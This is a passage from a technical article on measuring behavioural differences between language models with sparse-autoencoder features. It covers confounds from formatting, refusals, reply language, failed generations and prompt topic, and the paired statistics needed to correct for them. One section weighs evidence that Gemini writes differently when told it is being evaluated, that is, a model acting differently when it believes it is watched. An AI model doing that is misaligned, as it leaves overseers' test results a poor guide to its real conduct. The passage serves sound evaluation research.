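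The first two rows describe the same tables. The SAE's wording is clumsy, but its pipes and hyphens clearly refer to formatting rather than character. "Organized and structured information" is easier to misread because it can be read as praise for the thinking as well as the layout. Information can be well or badly organised whether or not it is in a table. The higher abstraction score reflects the wording of the hypothesis and doesn't mean that the method found a deeper difference.

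The hypothesis about narrative has the highest abstraction score of the six, although much of it may only describe a lack of headings. It may also describe some other difference, since the judge applied it to only 15.6% of pairs and would presumably have applied it to more if a lack of headings were enough. Comparing pairs in which neither response has headings would help settle this.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a third method, which requires access to the probabilities that both models assign to possible next tokens. It finds the tokens where the two models' predictions disagree most. At each of these points, they sampled 20 continuations from each model. When a user asked for an anniversary message, both versions offered much the same options, but the preview put them under headings in all 20 continuations and the stable version put their titles in bold in all 20. In a mathematics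 answer, the preview enclosed a matrix in double dollar signs and the stable version used single ones.

Grouping features that activate together would miss these substitutions. Headings and bold titles serve the same purpose, but an answer that uses one has less need for the other, so the two features may rarely activate together. The list would then contain two differences, more headings on one side and more bold type on the other, even though the two answers are organised in the same way.

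### From layout to "structured thinking"

Jiang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found differences that are further from form and closer to character. They gave the model 2,000 programming problems from a benchmark called APPS, with and without a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). The system prompts included "[You are being evaluated]" and "[You are being deployed in production]". The main result for the evaluation prompt was more "structured thinking" (+19%) and more formal definitions in an academic tone (+18%).

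The full list of verified hypotheses contains many differences of form. The only entry for the evaluation prompt that mentions academic writing describes using the word "The" to introduce a problem statement or formal analysis (+18.8). Others concern backticks around code and technical terms (+13.0), punctuation at the end of a sentence or code block, often before a new line (+15.5), and phrases such as "The problem asks us to" (+23.4). The closest match to "structured thinking" is a step-by-step analysis with lists and worked examples (+22.3). If these differences meant that the model reasons more carefully when it believes someone is testing it, test results would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

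One change could account for most of these differences. If the model wrote an explanation before its code in roughly an extra fifth of its responses, those responses would gain full sentences, with their articles and punctuation, and backticks around variable names. In Jiang and colleagues' example, the response opens with "The problem describes" and continues with "We are given". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that phrases like "We are given" and "The problem asks" can activate supposed reasoning features in text that contains no reasoning.

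The deployment prompt gives a stronger reason for doubt. Like the evaluation prompt, it produced more step-by-step breakdowns with lists (+18.2), more statements of a plan (+17.1) and more colons introducing a detailed explanation (+16.3). Such similar effects would be odd if being told of an evaluation caused the change. Perhaps any short bracketed instruction makes Gemini explain more. Jiang and colleagues compared each prompt only with no system prompt, not with the other prompt or a neutral one such as "[Today is Tuesday]". The experiment is good evidence that these system prompts change how Gemini writes, but it can't show that Gemini treats evaluation differently from deployment.

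Separating reasoning from layout also requires a measure that doesn't depend on how the response reads. APPS problems come with test cases, so running the programs could test whether the evaluation prompt leads to more correct solutions, but Jiang and colleagues' judge only read the responses. One of their language-model baselines proposed that the evaluation prompt led to a better grasp of the problem and correct implementations (+3.7), but that figure also comes from a judge reading text. The same baseline found more responses with an incomplete solution or thought process (+12.6), which doesn't suggest that the programs were better.

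Writing out steps before an answer can help a language model reach the right one, so a change in how it explains may also be a change in how it reasons. A rise in correct solutions could therefore come from the change in explanation, which would be a different finding from the model making more effort because of a test.

Another approach is to test the features directly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each supposed reasoning feature into ordinary web text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation of between 45% and 90% of the features. These percentages include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting tokens, so they don't measure the share of features that respond only to words.

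The study then ran 248 of the remaining features through the same falsification test as its 37 Llama features, and all of them failed both times. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write text that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't activate it. The result doesn't rule out that an SAE spreads reasoning over many features. A similar test for Gemini 2.5 Flash would add "The problem asks us to" to responses that contain only code. If this activated the features behind "structured thinking", their labels would deserve little trust.

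### Two cheap checks

Regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, can count markdown elements without a language model. Counting code blocks first and then ignoring their contents works best, because code contains many of the characters that markdown uses.

| Element | Pattern to look for | Likely false match |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | One to six hashes and a space at the start of a line | Comments in unmarked code |
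| Table | A row of hyphens and pipes beneath a row with pipes | Tables drawn in plain text |
| Bullet | A hyphen, asterisk or plus sign and a space at the start of a line | Dashes before dialogue |
| Bold type | Text between double asterisks | Powers in unmarked code |
| Equation | Text between single or double dollar signs, or LaTeX brackets | Prices |

The pattern that detects equations must match both single and double dollar signs. If it matched only double ones, the two Gemini versions could seem to differ in how often they write equations when they differ only in which delimiter they use. Counting the formatting elements in each response, as Sun and colleagues do, also shows differences that checking only for their presence would miss, such as one bold phrase per answer versus ten.

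These counts help in interpreting features. In the Gemini comparison, the rate of tables differs by 13.2 points. If a feature labelled "weighs alternatives carefully" also differed by about 13 points, and nearly all the responses in which it was active contained tables, the tables would be the obvious explanation. The counts can also be used to check the judge. Kempf and colleagues note that their hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4% of held-out pairs (57 pairs), reasonably close to the measured difference. The SAE's version of the same hypothesis applied to only 9.2% (46 pairs), so the wording alone can affect the count.

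The second check is to recalculate the frequency difference using only responses without markdown. Suppose that a feature labelled "systematic explanation" is active in 90% of formatted responses and 15% of plain ones, whichever model wrote them. For the invented models above, the feature is then active in 60% of Model A's responses and 37.5% of Model B's, a gap of 22.5 points that falls to zero among plain responses. If Model A also asks users what they meant 12 points more often than Model B, with or without markdown, that difference remains.

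The plain responses should come from the same prompts for both models, because a model that formats most of its answers may leave only greetings and one-line facts unformatted. In the example, Model A has 400 plain responses and Model B has 700, so both responses are plain for somewhere between 100 and 400 of the 1,000 prompts. A real difference may not show up in such a small and unusual set, particularly if it occurs in complex tasks that models nearly always answer with formatting. The check is therefore worth repeating on pairs in which both models use markdown. Stripping the markdown from every response would keep all the prompts, but it changes the text being compared. Formatted answers also tend to be longer, and separating the effects of formatting and length requires a statistical adjustment.

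Even in plain text, a difference between models may reflect wording rather than disposition. When Sun and colleagues told the four open-weight models to avoid markdown and other formatting, a classifier still identified which model wrote a response 91.4% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the instruction.

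## Responses in another language, refusals and failed responses

Instead of an ordinary answer, a model sometimes produces a one-line apology, a reply in a different language, a sentence that repeats until the token limit, or no text at all. If one model does this more often than another, hundreds of features can change frequency together, even when the two models' ordinary answers are identical.

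The arithmetic is the same in every case, because a model's responses are a mixture of kinds. Suppose that every response belongs to exactly one kind *k*. Model A produces that kind in a share $s_{A,k}$ of its responses, and feature *i* is active in a fraction $f_{A,k}(i)$ of them. Its feature frequency is then

$$F_A(i) = \sum_k s_{A,k}\, f_{A,k}(i)$$

Two models can therefore differ on a feature because they produce the kinds in different shares, or because they write differently within a kind. The frequency difference splits exactly into these two parts:

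$$D(i) = \sum_k (s_{A,k}-s_{B,k})\,\bar f_k(i) + \sum_k \bar s_k\,\big(f_{A,k}(i)-f_{B,k}(i)\big)$$

A bar marks the average of the two models' values. The ranked list shows only the total.

### How refusals shift the other features

Suppose a feature is active in 40% of answers and in no refusals. If Model A refuses 5% of the prompts and Model B refuses 25%, the feature is active in 38% of Model A's responses (0.95 × 40%) and 30% of Model B's (0.75 × 40%). The models differ by 8 points even though their answers are identical.

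The same 20-point difference in refusals creates a gap between the models in every feature that appears only in answers. The gap is 12 points for a feature in 60% of answers and 3 points, which is Jiang and colleagues' threshold, for a feature in 15%. Any feature in more than 15% of answers therefore becomes a candidate, whether it responds to worked examples, practical tips or bullet points. Someone summarizing these candidates could easily conclude that Model A is more thorough, when the only difference is that Model B answers less often.

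A difference in refusals can also hide a real difference in the answers. If the feature is active in 48% of Model B's answers instead of 40%, its overall frequency for Model B is 36%, still below Model A's 38%. The unequal shares contribute 8.8 points in Model A's favour, and the answers contribute 6.8 points in Model B's. The net difference of 2 points is below the threshold, so the list omits the feature even though its frequency in the two models' answers differs by 8 points.

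How much this matters depends on the prompts. In ordinary chat, where few requests give a model any reason to refuse, the refusal rates might differ by one or two percentage points, which moves the 40% feature by less than a point. Differences in refusal wording can have a larger effect. If both models refuse 4% of prompts, but one always apologises and the other never does, the apology feature differs by 4 points, enough to appear on the list.

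### Refusal rate and refusal wording

How often a model refuses a given set of requests is an important disposition, while the stock phrase it refuses with is a surface property. Recent measurements show how weakly the two can be related. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, counting reasoning modes separately, on 200 harmful prompts from 14 categories. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response did what the user asked and, if not, how it declined. Its judgments about compliance matched those of human annotators on 95 of 100 sampled responses.

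OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 make a useful pair, because they refused almost equally often.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 36 | 29 |
| Partial answers | 7 | 5 |
| Refusals in the model's own words | 157 (78.5%) | 159 (79.5%) |
| Responses blocked by the provider | 0 | 7 |
| Refusals that apologise | 94% | 0% |
| Refusals that call the request wrong | 4% | 78% |
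| Refusals that supply a safer alternative | 7% | 35% |

Over all 200 prompts, an ideal apology feature would be active in about 74% of GPT-4o's responses and none of Sonnet's. GPT-4o's text is more apologetic, but it would be a mistake to infer that GPT-4o is more cautious or more reluctant to help.

GPT-4o's wording is also repetitive. Li and colleagues found that 72% of its 144 bare refusals (those that give no reason) were identical. The core template is "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." So about 104 of its 200 responses were the same sentence, and every feature active on that sentence has a frequency of at least 52%. Features for apologies, inability, requests and short closing sentences could all enter the list because of this sentence.

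The two Llama 3.1 models show the opposite pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 91.5% of the prompts and the 70-billion-parameter model refused 77%, but their refusals are worded much the same. Neither model's refusals contain apologies, and the properties of wording that Li and colleagues recorded differ by only 2.4 percentage points on average. A researcher who compared only the wording would miss the 14.5-point difference in how often the models refuse.

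Comparisons between old and new releases are especially prone to this confound, because newer models apologise less often when they refuse. GPT-4o apologised in 94% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 40% and GPT-5.3 in 4%. Anthropic's models show a similar decline, from over 90% for Claude Opus 3 to 0% for Sonnet 4.6. Each model's wording is also stable. When Li and colleagues collected new responses from 13 of the models with a partly different set of prompts, the rates for each property of wording changed by only 3.4 points on average. A difference in templates will therefore reappear reliably when a comparison is repeated, but this doesn't show whether the models differ in more than wording.

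Refusals also contain more than template wording. Telling users that their request is wrong is part of how a model treats them, and offering a safer alternative, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 67% of its refusals, is a form of help. These properties should be measured separately from style, but they are harder to judge. The judge's labels matched the human labels in 97% of refusals for apologies but only 83% for alternatives.

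The wording of refusals can affect which requests a model refuses, at least when that wording is part of the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on refusals in 15 different phrasings, with the explanation after each refusal left unchanged. These models complied with more harmless requests that look harmful than models trained on one stock phrase did, but with fewer than models trained on the explanations alone. This is a reason to measure both wording and refusal rate rather than infer one from the other.

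A single model can also frame its refusals in different ways. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered models' activations along 11 directions associated with refusal, then had a judge sort the resulting refusals into five framings, such as claiming to be unable to help. The most common framing depended on the direction. Labels that record only whether a model refused don't capture this variation.

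### Reporting refusals first

A comparison should therefore report each model's refusal rate over all the prompts and, separately, the feature differences among the prompts that both models answered. In the invented example, the refusal rates would be 5% and 25%, and the 40% feature would show no difference. A comparison of how the models word their refusals should use the prompts that both refused. There are at least 116 of these for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.6.

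This requires a way of recognising refusals that works equally well for both models. The simplest is to look for stock phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) uses a list of openings such as "i'm sorry", "i cannot", "it is not ethical" and "no,". Such a list is fast, but it would wrongly flag a condolence that begins "I'm sorry for your loss" or a good answer that begins "No, you don't need a permit". It would also miss a refusal that opens in an unusual way. Worse, the errors depend on each model's wording, which the researcher is trying to separate from its refusal rate.

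*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a language model finds the first clause anywhere in the response that explicitly declines all or part of the request, and copies out its opening words. Calling the request illegal or harmful doesn't count unless the response also includes a statement that the model won't or can't help. The rule handles condolences and unusual openings well, but it misses refusals that contain no such statement, such as a lecture or a change of subject. Li and colleagues classed 34% of Qwen3-8B's refusals in reasoning mode as implicit, and none of Claude Opus 4.6's in the same mode. Their definition of "implicit" includes some statements of inability that the stricter rule would catch, so the rule might miss fewer than a third of Qwen's refusals, but it would still make Qwen seem more compliant than it is.

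A judge that checks whether the response delivers what the user requested avoids this problem, and it can put partial answers in a separate category. A response that refuses half of a request and answers the other half contains both the refusal template and the features of an answer, so including it in either group contaminates that group. Partial answers made up 3.75% of all responses in Li and colleagues' data and 8.5% for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode.

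The drawback of the second part is that the models' own behaviour selects the prompts, a problem with any selection based on something the model controls. This can remove most of the prompts. GPT-4o answered 43 of the 200 prompts, at least in part, and Sonnet 4.6 answered 34, so they can share at most 34. The shared prompts are also not a representative sample. GPT-4o refused every prompt about indiscriminate weapons, while Sonnet refused half, so none of these prompts remains and the comparison can't show how Sonnet answers the other half.

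GPT-4o and Sonnet have nearly the same overall refusal rate, but they refuse different kinds of prompts. On defamation, GPT-4o refused 42% of prompts and Sonnet 91%. On specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions, GPT-4o refused 20% and Sonnet 60%. Each of these categories contains only 10 to 13 prompts, so the percentages are rough, but gaps of 40 points or more are hard to explain by chance alone. Comparing only the overall rates, or only the prompts that both models answered, would not show this difference.

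### Responses in another language

Collections of real chatbot conversations contain prompts in many languages, and models don't always reply in the language of the prompt. If 5% of the prompts are in Serbian, and one model answers them in Serbian while the other answers in English, the frequency of any feature for Serbian text differs by up to 5 percentage points. This difference is easy to recognise and may be worth reporting. The effect on features that are supposed to represent content is harder to determine.

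Serbian is unusually good for studying this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and software can convert one into the other without loss. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses 300 sentences in Serbian, English and Russian, along with paraphrases. For each pair of texts, it computes an overlap *J*, the number of features active on the last token of both texts divided by the number active on the last token of either. The results below are averages over all 62 layers of Gemma-3-27B. The last column converts *J* into the share of one text's features that the other also has, which is $2J/(1+J)$ if the two texts have equally many active features.

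| Texts compared | What they share | Overlap | Features in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic script | Language, wording, meaning | 0.73 | 84% |
| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | Language, script, meaning | 0.63 | 77% |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Script, meaning | 0.50 | 67% |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | Meaning | 0.39 | 56% |
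| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | Nothing | 0.13 | 23% |

Some features clearly track meaning, since texts that share only their meaning still overlap three times as much as unrelated texts. But changing the language replaces about a third of the active features, even when the script and meaning stay the same. Changing only the script replaces about a sixth. When two models respond in different languages, much of the difference between their feature lists will therefore be unrelated to what they said.

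The labels make this worse. The study selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels describe content, so they should also be active on the Serbian versions. At layer 53, they missed an English paraphrase 7.3% of the time, the original Russian sentence 15.4% and the Serbian versions 30.1%, about four times the English rate. They missed Serbian more often in Cyrillic (34.6%) than the identical text in Latin script (25.6%). One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about a leader named Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic, a gap its label doesn't indicate.

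At these rates, a feature for a subject that comes up in 40% of answers would be active in 37% of English answers and 28% of Serbian ones. Researchers would then hypothesize that the model writing in English discusses the subject more. If only 5% of the responses are in Serbian, the overall frequency changes by less than half a point. The effect therefore matters mainly when many responses change language or when researchers compare models on prompts in one less common language.

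The exact figures may not apply to chatbot responses. Features qualified only if they were active in English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian is an upper bound, although this doesn't affect the comparison of the two scripts. The miss rates come only from Gemma models and were measured on the last token of a single sentence. Max-pooling over a whole response would probably lower them, because it gives a feature many more chances to be active.

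Max-pooling raises a different problem. The same content takes more tokens in some languages, so there are more tokens on which a feature could be active. With Gemma's tokenizer, English needs 1.24 tokens per word, while Serbian needs 1.98 in Latin script and 2.26 in Cyrillic. A limit of 1,024 tokens therefore allows about 826 words of English but only 453 of Cyrillic Serbian, so the same answer may be complete in English and cut off in Serbian.

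### One model in six languages

Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve prompts in six European languages, three times each. Responses averaged 266.4 words in French, 213.4 in English and 204.9 in German. Lists appeared in 75.0% of the French responses and 63.9% of the German ones. A comparison that mixes languages can therefore introduce differences in length and formatting, even if the same model wrote both sets of responses.

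The evidence for a difference in length is better than the evidence for a difference in lists. With only 36 responses per language, the list rates of 75.0% and 63.9% differ by just four responses, 27 against 23. German joins into one word what French writes as several, so some of the 30% gap in word count may come from spelling conventions instead of content. Counting tokens with the reader model's tokenizer would directly measure how many positions the features can activate at.

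One of Baluta's prompts bears on the claim that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities. In it, a user says that some unnamed people thought it would be better if "we" didn't come, and asks what to do. In German, Claude asked for more information in all three runs. In French it went on to give reflective guidance, and in Spanish, Italian and Romanian, according to the results, it went straight to practical advice. But the paper's discussion describes a Spanish response that sets out several interpretations and asks for clarification, so the languages may differ less than the results suggest. For another prompt about emotional support, only the German responses gave a crisis line number.

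These are differences in conduct, but a researcher can't attribute them to differences between the models. If Model A answered more prompts in German than Model B did, its rate of "asks for clarification" might be higher because of the extra German responses. Language is still more than a surface feature, since a German-speaking user does get different treatment, so the sensible unit of comparison is the model in a given language. A researcher can record the language of each prompt and response, report how often each model replies in the user's language, and calculate feature differences from pairs in which both responses are in the same language. For languages with two scripts, the script needs to match as well.

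### Loops, empty responses and cut-off responses

Some responses are failures of generation. The fine-tuned gemma-2-9b-it in Kempf and colleagues' study had learned to implicitly assume that the user is a woman. Neither the SAE method nor the method based on a language model found that assumption, but both reported that the model's responses occasionally broke down.

This model usually writes brief answers but sometimes gets stuck, which explains why two of the SAE hypotheses about it seem to contradict each other. One describes shorter, more direct answers and applied to 32.7% of held-out pairs. The other describes repetitive, nonsensical or "excessively verbose" text and applied to 7.0%. The verbosity is a malfunction and shouldn't be counted as part of the model's usual style.

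Empty responses activate no features, so they lower every feature's frequency in proportion. If 9.5% of a model's responses are empty, a feature active in 40% of the others has an overall frequency of 36.2%. The 3.8-point gap from a model without empty responses is enough to put the feature on the list. A rate of 9.5% is realistic for harmful prompts. Li and colleagues found that 19 of 200 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 19 from Grok 4.20, contained no text from the model because the provider's safety filter had blocked them.

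Such a block is a kind of refusal, but it comes from the service rather than in the model's words. Counting these blocks can change which model refuses more often. Grok 4.20 refused 70.5% of the prompts in its own words, 8 points below GPT-4o. With the blocked responses included, its figure is 80%, 1.5 points above GPT-4o. The higher figure is the relevant one for comparing products, because users get no help either way. The two figures belong in separate rows when the comparison is between models.

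Token limits affect the model that writes longer responses more. Kempf and colleagues capped the length of generation, which cuts off the ends of that model's long responses, including any closing advice, warning or offer of further help. Jiang and colleagues limited the length of the texts they analysed, which excludes its longest responses entirely.

Simple rules catch most of these failures. The threshold below for detecting loops is a starting point, and reading a few dozen flagged responses will show whether it suits the data.

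| Failure | Rule for flagging it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Fewer than half of the response's ten-word sequences are distinct | Song lyrics, code, or a user who asked for repetition |
| Empty response | No characters remain after removing spaces and line breaks | Whether the provider reports a safety block, an error or an exhausted token allowance |
| Cut-off response | The provider reports that generation stopped at the limit, or the token count equals the limit | Whether the limit also includes hidden reasoning |

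The mixture formula works only if each response belongs to one kind, but a response that loops usually also hits the limit. To avoid counting it twice, the researcher can apply the rules in the order of the table and count each response under the first rule it meets. The researcher can then report the rate of each failure for each model and recalculate the feature differences without the flagged pairs. Regenerating only the failed responses hides a real difference between the models unless the report also gives the original failure rates.

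The judge can also fail. Li and colleagues could not classify 17 of their 3,200 responses. When they tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge, its provider returned nothing usable for 5 of 100 responses, which concerned malware, the release of toxic gas and armed drones. Missing verdicts are therefore most likely on the most dangerous requests, where a difference in what two models are willing to do matters most.

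## Topic differences and comparison within the same prompt

A response's topic affects its features as much as its form does, and the user largely decides the topic. If two models receive different requests, the feature differences will partly reflect differences between their users. This happens when researchers take the two sets of responses from different logs, and also in long conversations, even when both conversations begin with the same prompt.

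### Responses from different logs

Suppose that 60% of the requests in Model A's log are about coding, compared with 30% in Model B's. A feature for step-by-step instructions is active in half of the coding answers from either model and in no other answers. Applied to topics, the mixture formula gives the feature a frequency of 30% for Model A (0.6 × 50%) and 15% for Model B (0.3 × 50%). This 15-point gap is five times the threshold that Jiang and colleagues use. Someone summarizing these results might call Model A more methodical, even though both models give step-by-step instructions equally often when they answer coding questions.

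SAE features pick up topics easily. In Jiang and colleagues' test on film descriptions, some of the top features corresponded to genres, such as action. Genre was the difference planted in that test, but in a comparison of two models, topic differences would obscure the ones that matter.

Even logs from one product can differ from week to week. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations, across 20 categories of misbehaviour. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with a new model. OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so the users' requests may explain only part of the variation. In a cleaner comparison, GPT-5.4 continued conversations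 from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's, with the same sampling setup. In the most affected category, the rate of misbehaviour differed between the two sets of conversations by a factor of about 2.5.

### Giving both models the same prompts

The obvious remedy is to give both models the same prompts, so that each prompt yields a within-prompt pair of responses. For any one feature, every pair then falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented example with 1,000 prompts:

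| | Active in B's response | Not active in B's response |
|---|---|---|
| Active in A's response | 200 | 120 (*b*) |
| Not active in A's response | 80 (*c*) | 600 |

The feature is active in 320 of Model A's responses and 280 of Model B's. The 200 prompts where both show it cancel out, which leaves

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{120-80}{1000} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues subtract one overall frequency from the other without matching up the pairs, and this gives exactly the same 4 points. Sharing the prompts is enough to keep differences in the requests out of the estimate. Matching the pairs helps with a separate problem, which is deciding whether 4 points could be chance.

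McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 200 prompts on which the models disagree. If neither model were more inclined to show the feature, these prompts should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{40^2}{200} = 8$$

Its square root is a *z* of about 2.8, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.5% of the time. A calculation that ignores the pairs gives

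$$z = \frac{0.32-0.28}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.32 \times 0.68}{1000}+\dfrac{0.28 \times 0.72}{1000}}} \approx 1.95$$

which just misses the usual 5% level (*z* = 1.96).

The paired test is more sensitive because much of the variation comes from the prompts. A question about medicine tends to activate medical features in both responses, and the unpaired calculation treats this shared variation as noise. If the feature appeared in both responses only as often as expected by chance, on about 90 prompts instead of 200, the paired *z* would also be 1.95. The gain can be larger. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether a compressed model has lost accuracy. When two versions of a model each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on 10% of them, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

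Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since these cost money and add nothing to the test. In a comparison of dispositions, this would inflate the difference. The 4-point gap in the example becomes 20 points if only the 200 disagreements are kept. When there are few disagreements, they recommend calculating the coin-toss probability exactly. Their version of the test detects change in only one direction, so a comparison in which either model might lead needs the two-sided version.

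Kempf and colleagues have a judge decide which response in a pair fits a hypothesis better, or whether neither does. They point out that a hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model has the same net difference, 10 points, as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time. The evidence for the first is much stronger, however. On 500 pairs, the first would split 50 to 0 (*z* = 7.1) and the second 275 to 225 (*z* = 2.2).

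Even when two models answer the same prompts, the overall difference between them depends on the mix of topics. Suppose Model A shows a feature 10 percentage points more often than Model B on coding prompts and 5 points less often on everything else. Model A leads by 4 points overall if 60% of the prompts are about coding, but Model B leads by half a point if only 30% are. Both results are correct for their own prompts, so a researcher should report the difference by topic as well as overall.

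The choice of prompts limits how far a finding generalizes. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute for recent ChatGPT logs. Their predictions of misbehaviour rates after release were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent logs. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to rank models with similar rates.

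### Several responses to each prompt

A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so a difference on one prompt may be an accident of sampling. With several responses per model, the natural quantity for prompt *j* is the share of Model A's responses that show the feature minus the share of Model B's, written $d_j$. The estimate is the average $\bar d$ over the *n* prompts, and its standard error is

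$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (d_j-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out this paired formula for question scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends sampling several answers to each question to reduce the variance.

Here *n* is the number of prompts, not responses. Five responses per model to 200 prompts give 1,000 pairs, but the five pairs from one prompt resemble each other. If their differences have a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is about 1.7 times what 1,000 independent pairs would give, and an apparent *z* of 2.8 falls to about 1.6. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, avoids treating related responses as independent by resampling them in whole groups. To compare two models, this method draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all ten responses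 to each, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval.

Rewordings of one question should also be kept together when resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests for self-interest with 30 questions, each in six versions, and resamples the 30 questions rather than the 180 versions. For a fixed number of responses, adding new prompts reduces the error more than repeating the same ones. Repeats are most useful when suitable prompts are scarce, as with carefully written harmful requests.

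Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model and should find no difference. The test is easy to add to an SAE comparison and shows how much of the list comes from chance. For example, if a feature appears in only one of the two samples on 200 of 1,000 prompts, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3 points about 3% of the time, so about 30 of 1,000 such features would pass Jiang and colleagues' threshold.

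### Testing tens of thousands of features

Even if two models didn't differ, testing all 65,536 features at the 5% level could produce about 3,300 apparent differences. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 5% by the number of tests. A difference is then significant only if its *p*-value is below about 0.0000008, which corresponds to a *z* of about 4.9. With 200 disagreements, this requires a gap of 7 points, so the 4-point difference in the example would not be significant.

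Holm's method is slightly less strict. It sorts the *p*-values and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It remains valid when features tend to be active together, as formatting features do. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applies it to 40 McNemar tests of how models respond to different prompts. In one of these, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rejected 15 of 20 flawed problems under one prompt and 18 under another. Four problems were rejected only under the second prompt and one only under the first, which gives *p* = 0.38 before correction and 1 after.

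Dividing the significance threshold by 65,536 makes modest differences hard to detect, but there are two fair ways to reduce the number of tests. One is to drop features with very few disagreements. A feature with fewer than 22 can't pass the Bonferroni threshold even if every disagreement favours the same model. Selecting features by their number of disagreements doesn't bias McNemar's test, because the test takes that number as given, but selecting them by the size of the gap would.

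The other way is to find candidates with one set of prompts and test them on another. If the first set produces 200 candidates, the results on the second set need correcting for only 200 tests, and the required *z* falls from 4.9 to about 3.7. Kempf and colleagues already evaluate their hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts, so a corrected test would need no new responses.

These corrections account only for chance differences. For the two Qwen models, length alone can produce a 50-point gap in a feature's frequency. If the feature appeared independently in the two responses to each prompt, that gap would give a *z* of about 20 over 1,000 pairs, which would remain significant after any correction.

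### Differences that remain within a prompt

Pairing holds the request constant, but the models' answers can still differ in length and format. The Qwen models differed in length and the Gemini versions differed in their use of tables on shared prompts. A model that usually writes long answers will write the longer one in most pairs. Adding more pairs only measures the effect of this difference more precisely, and removing the effect requires adjusting for length and format.

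*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of how people rate chatbots, shows how much surface variation remains among answers to the same prompt. It analyses 1,396 people's ratings, from 1 to 100, of 29,347 responses from 21 models. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and one person rated all their answers. The regression gives every conversation its own baseline, so it compares only answers to the same prompt. It also controls for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

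Of the 12 properties measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. The figure for relevance to the prompt was 3.69, for lists and headings 1.93, and for phrases expressing caution almost zero (0.05). Refusal language was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

These associations with human ratings show that answers to one prompt vary enough in length for length to outweigh every other property measured, but they don't show how strongly length affects SAE features. People also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. A judge that reads pairs of responses might make a similar inference, although the study tested only people.

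The control for the producing model removes each model's average effect on the ratings, including any effect of that model's usual output length. A researcher comparing how often a feature appears in two models' outputs can't use the same control, because it would remove the difference between the models' averages, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

### When conversations drift apart

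Topic differences return in longer conversations. Suppose a user asks two models how to start a vegetable garden. Model A gives a short plan and offers to make a planting calendar, which the user accepts. Model B asks about the soil, and the user says it is heavy clay. By the fourth turn, one conversation is about dates and the other is about drainage, so the features differ too. The models caused this divergence, but a feature for calendars is weak evidence of either model's character.

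Analysing only the first response avoids the problem, since both models have seen the same text. Chen, Zheng and Zhu do this in their main analysis. But some behaviour appears only later. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a simulated user reveals requirements over several turns, describes models that at first recognise a project as too large but then accept each new demand and end up writing a plan for all of it. The models are more likely to object when the same information arrives in a single prompt. A comparison of first responses would miss how readily each model accepts added demands.

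Another option is to write the user's turns in advance and send the same ones to both models, but *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises benchmarks with prewritten turns for producing unnatural, shallow conversations. A scripted turn such as "I'll take the second option" makes no sense if the model offered only one. Scripts can also make a task easier. In *TurnFlow*, models passed 43.5% of the time on 200 matched cases when fixed templates supplied the information and 36.5% when the simulated user reacted to the models' replies.

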